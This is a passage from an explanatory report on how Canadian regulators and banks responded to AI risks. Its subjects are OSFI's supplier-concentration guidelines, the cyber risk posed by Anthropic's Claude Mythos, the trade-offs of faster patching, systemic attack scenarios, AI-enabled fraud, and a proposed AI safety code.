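The new guideline will not apply to all of the survey's respondents. The draft included federally regulated private pension plans, but the final version excludes them, as Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) explains. Pension funds were among the respondents who planned to use AI in their investment risk models. The guideline also does not cover investment fund managers, and workshop participants thought less regulated firms might adopt complex AI tools faster than banks.

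OSFI (2023) published Guideline B-10, which deals with outside suppliers, on April 24, 2023, and it took effect on May 1, 2024. According to Fasken's *OSFI released new B-10 guideline on third-party risk management* (2023), the guideline distinguishes between two kinds of concentration, one where an institution relies too heavily on one supplier and another where one supplier serves many institutions.

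Some respondents to OSFI's consultation objected that a bank can check its own contracts but not its competitors'. OSFI replied that institutions should assess systemic concentration risk "to the greatest extent possible". Each of the ten lenders in the example could do that and still not learn that the other nine had bought the same model. OSFI plans to collect supplier data to close that gap.

OSFI's guidelines bind financial institutions but not the AI and cloud companies that serve them. At the October workshop, 52% of participants favoured new legislation to regulate AI service providers, and 44% favoured common testing and certification. Participants pointed to the United Kingdom, which in 2024 introduced a regime that sets resilience standards for critical suppliers to the financial sector.

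## Cyber attacks and fraud: the response to Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, less than four weeks after the Bank's survey closed, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser, including those banks use. The company decided not to release the model to the public, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let a group of large technology companies and the US bank JPMorgan Chase use Mythos to look for flaws in their own products.

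### From the preview to the Senate hearing

That week the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. The Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group also met, on Friday, April 10. The Bank of Canada leads this partnership, whose members include the six largest banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the federal finance department and OSFI. A person familiar with the discussions said executives shared information and views, and the meeting was not about any active or imminent threat. OSFI said it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines.

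The Star does not name anyone who attended. Rogers may have been there, since the Bank leads the group and the meeting was for executives, but there is no evidence that she was. A spokesperson said the Bank knew of the issue and took cyber security very seriously.

A week later, during the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in Washington, Macklem said that financial systems around the world needed to "come to grips" with the risks of models like Mythos. Lord (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks* that Macklem did not regard Mythos as a one-off event and thought nobody yet knew its full implications. Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne called the model a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies.

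On April 29, OSFI emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of banks and insurers. It warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy of the email through an access-to-information request. The redacted advice is probably close to that in OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated April that also names Mythos and warns in similar words that there is less time to mitigate risks.

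At the May 6 hearing of the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy, a senator asked Macklem whether AI posed major risks to the security of the currency. According to the transcript, he answered by describing the cyber risks that new versions of Claude had brought to light. He said the Bank and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal agency, were talking with Anthropic and the banks to make sure they were ready. He thought the risks were "not really all that new", but said AI had made it faster to find and exploit flaws and that attackers no longer had to be experts. He offered no guarantees, and said the system had to be able to respond if an incident occurred.

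Rogers spoke at the same hearing about stablecoins, lending rules and small businesses' use of AI, but not about Mythos, cyber attacks or fraud. Her sentence on cyber attacks in the May 28 statement did not name Mythos.

### Why faster updates carry their own risk

When someone finds a flaw in software, its maker writes a correction, called a patch. Banks test a patch before installing it, because changing one program can break another that depends on it. Many institutions test and install patches on a fixed schedule, which works as long as attackers take longer to exploit a flaw than banks take to fix it. Bruce Ross, who heads AI at Royal Bank of Canada, said in June that attack methods can now emerge as soon as someone identifies a flaw, GDN Online reported.

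In its May report, the Bank of Canada concluded that firms would have to update their software more often and with less time for each update, and that this could create operational risk. An example with invented numbers shows why. If each update has a probability p of causing an outage, and the updates fail independently, the chance of at least one outage in n updates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each update has a 1% risk of causing an outage, a bank that updates once a month has an 11% chance of causing at least one outage during the year. Updating every week cuts the average wait for a patch from about 15 days to between three and four, but raises the chance of an outage to 41%. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each update to 2%, the chance rises to 65%.

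The trade-off may be less severe than that, because weekly updates are smaller and each one may be safer. OSFI advised institutions to streamline testing so they could update often, and to keep a current list of the equipment and software that their critical operations depend on. A bank that cannot install a patch immediately can restrict access and divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. All of this is harder with old software, and banks run some of the oldest software of any industry, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

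OSFI partly agreed with Macklem. It wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, "accelerates existing risks", but it also called the technology a transformation of the threat environment. Both descriptions can be right, because faster attacks can hit more institutions at once. If an attack takes weeks of expert work, criminals may hit one bank first, which gives the others time to learn from it. OSFI warned that AI makes attackers more likely to exploit flaws at many institutions almost simultaneously. The types of attack may be familiar, but several operational losses on the same day endanger the financial system much more than the same losses spread over a year.

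### How one attack could reach many institutions

Attackers can reach several banks at once by breaking into a system the banks share. The Bank of Canada wrote that both the cyber risk and the risk from hurried updates are greater because financial institutions widely rely on the same systems, vendors and infrastructure. An attack on any of these could disrupt banking services, expose confidential data or force a trading or payments platform offline. The Bank did not estimate how likely such an attack was.

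Suppose an attack shuts down a payments platform. A retailer has $5 million in its account and owes that sum to a manufacturer, which needs the money to repay a loan that day. The retailer cannot send the money, so the manufacturer misses its repayment, and the lender goes without cash it was counting on for its own payments. No one has made a bad loan, but lenders cannot easily tell a borrower whose money is stuck from one who has run out, and they may hold on to their cash until they can.

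An attack on a trading platform would cause a different problem. Funds facing margin calls usually sell assets to raise cash. If the attack closes one market, they must sell in another, where prices may then fall too.

Data theft can damage confidence even though it does not stop payments. If a supplier to five banks loses the records of one bank's customers, customers of the other four may wonder whether their own records are safe, and some may move their deposits. Altered data would be worse, because a bank that does not know which balances are correct may be unable to reopen.

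Suppliers' systems also fail without an attack, but an attack can be harder to recover from. The attacker may choose a moment when markets are already under strain, and engineers have to be sure the intruder is gone before they restart the systems. Like banks, suppliers are under pressure to update quickly. OSFI warned that suppliers might struggle to keep their services running while constantly repairing flaws, and a faulty update from a shared supplier can reach all its customers at once.

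### Defensive use and access to the model

Software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them first, which is the purpose of Project Glasswing. OSFI has encouraged banks to use AI this way. In April, it warned that institutions without AI defences could fall further behind attackers who use AI. In July, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that institutions use frontier models to decide which flaws are most urgent and to speed up patching. Ross said that the industry was building its own AI defences.

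Canadian banks may not have had access to Mythos. By April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were testing it internally, according to The Star. The Canadian government has said it has access through Glasswing, but in July no Canadian bank that was asked would say whether it had access, The Next Web reported. Banks in the euro zone appeared to be excluded.

A bank without access to Mythos still benefits when a Glasswing member repairs a widely used operating system or browser, but it gets no such help with software it wrote itself. Restricting access also helps keep the model away from criminals, and giving it to every bank would increase the risk that they obtain it. The restriction will offer less protection if other developers' models become as capable.

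Relying on AI for defence brings back the problem of third-party concentration. If most banks use the same model to check their systems, they will all miss the flaws it misses. Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared heavy reliance on a few frontier models to the concentration of risk before the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web.

### Fraud

Fraud often exploits people's trust rather than software flaws, so patches do little to prevent it. AI lets scammers write convincing messages cheaply and in large numbers. OSFI's July bulletin lists automated phishing among the main threats from AI. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. The April bulletin recommends phishing-resistant login methods and cryptographic checks on internal messages so that employees can tell whether an instruction came from a colleague.

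The risk managers in the Bank's survey often mentioned fraud. At the Senate hearing, Macklem was asked about the underground economy and said that new technologies were making it easier for fraudsters to scam more people, and that Canada had to do a better job. He did not single out AI. He said the government was setting up a financial crimes agency, which he expected to take a couple of years to begin operating.

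Macklem gave the senators no figure for fraud losses, and OSFI's two bulletins contain none. Their statements support the view that AI makes scams easier, but give no basis for estimating how much AI has added to Canadians' losses.

Most scams are too small to threaten the financial system. If 10,000 customers each lost $5,000, the losses might ruin some of them, but a large bank could repay the full $50 million without being endangered. Fraud is more likely to threaten financial stability when a scammer tricks an employee into giving up the login to a system that many institutions share, or when false messages persuade depositors that their bank is failing.

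Scammers also have to move the money they steal, often through banks. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, downgraded Canada's supervision of financial institutions from "fully compliant" to "partially compliant". Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reported that Peter Routledge, the head of OSFI, defended OSFI's work in this area.

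### From advice to possible standards

OSFI's bulletins mostly list steps that institutions "can consider". The July bulletin, which OSFI published after Reuters asked about the April email, adds steps to address the risks of banks' own AI tools. OSFI suggests that banks test what happens when an AI system fails, prepare to do its work manually, limit what AI agents may do, and require suppliers to disclose their use of AI. It also warns that AI failures could affect several institutions at once.

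On October 7 Routledge told a Global Risk Institute conference in Toronto that OSFI, which had mostly left banks to manage AI themselves, might now set minimum standards in what he called a "safety code". According to Chouiekh, he was responding to models such as Mythos that criminals could use for cyber attacks, and to AI agents that work with little human oversight.

Routledge thought Canadian banks were generally prepared, but some more than others. This unevenness is the best argument for a minimum standard, because even a careful bank deals with less careful ones every day, and attackers can target the weakest. But OSFI had no draft of a standard or approved timetable, and Routledge said only that a consultation could begin as early as spring. OSFI also needed more AI specialists while federal agencies were under pressure to limit hiring.

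The next day OSFI (2026) released a risk update on frontier AI. The regulator described how AI amplifies other risks and called on institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing, according to The Canadian Press. Routledge presented resilience as a competitive advantage and said institutions that use AI responsibly while managing its risks would be in a position to thrive.

He has also argued for less caution. On November 2 he said that too much emphasis on stability in banking can stifle innovation, and OSFI was reconsidering whether years of added safeguards had done so (McIntyre, 2026, *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure*). This is compatible with an AI safety code. A regulator might accept that a small bank will sometimes fail because of bad business decisions and still insist that no bank give attackers a way into a system that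 all banks use. But a strict code could favour the largest banks, which can best afford to comply.

Concern about AI and cyber security has since grown in Canada and abroad. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI models were getting better at exploiting flaws, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*, published on September 1. By early December, cyber security was among the subjects that dominated the fourth-quarter earnings calls of Canada's six largest banks, Chouiekh (2026) reported in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks*.

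The newest worry is encryption, which keeps payments and logins secret. *Fears over AI's threat to encryption spark a race* (Balakrishnan, McIntyre and Reevely, 2026) reports warnings from industry experts that governments and businesses might be running out of time to adopt stronger methods as AI improves. A bank cannot fix a weak encryption method alone, because the institutions it exchanges messages with must switch too. The federal government plans to move the most important traffic on its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by 2031 and the rest by 2035.
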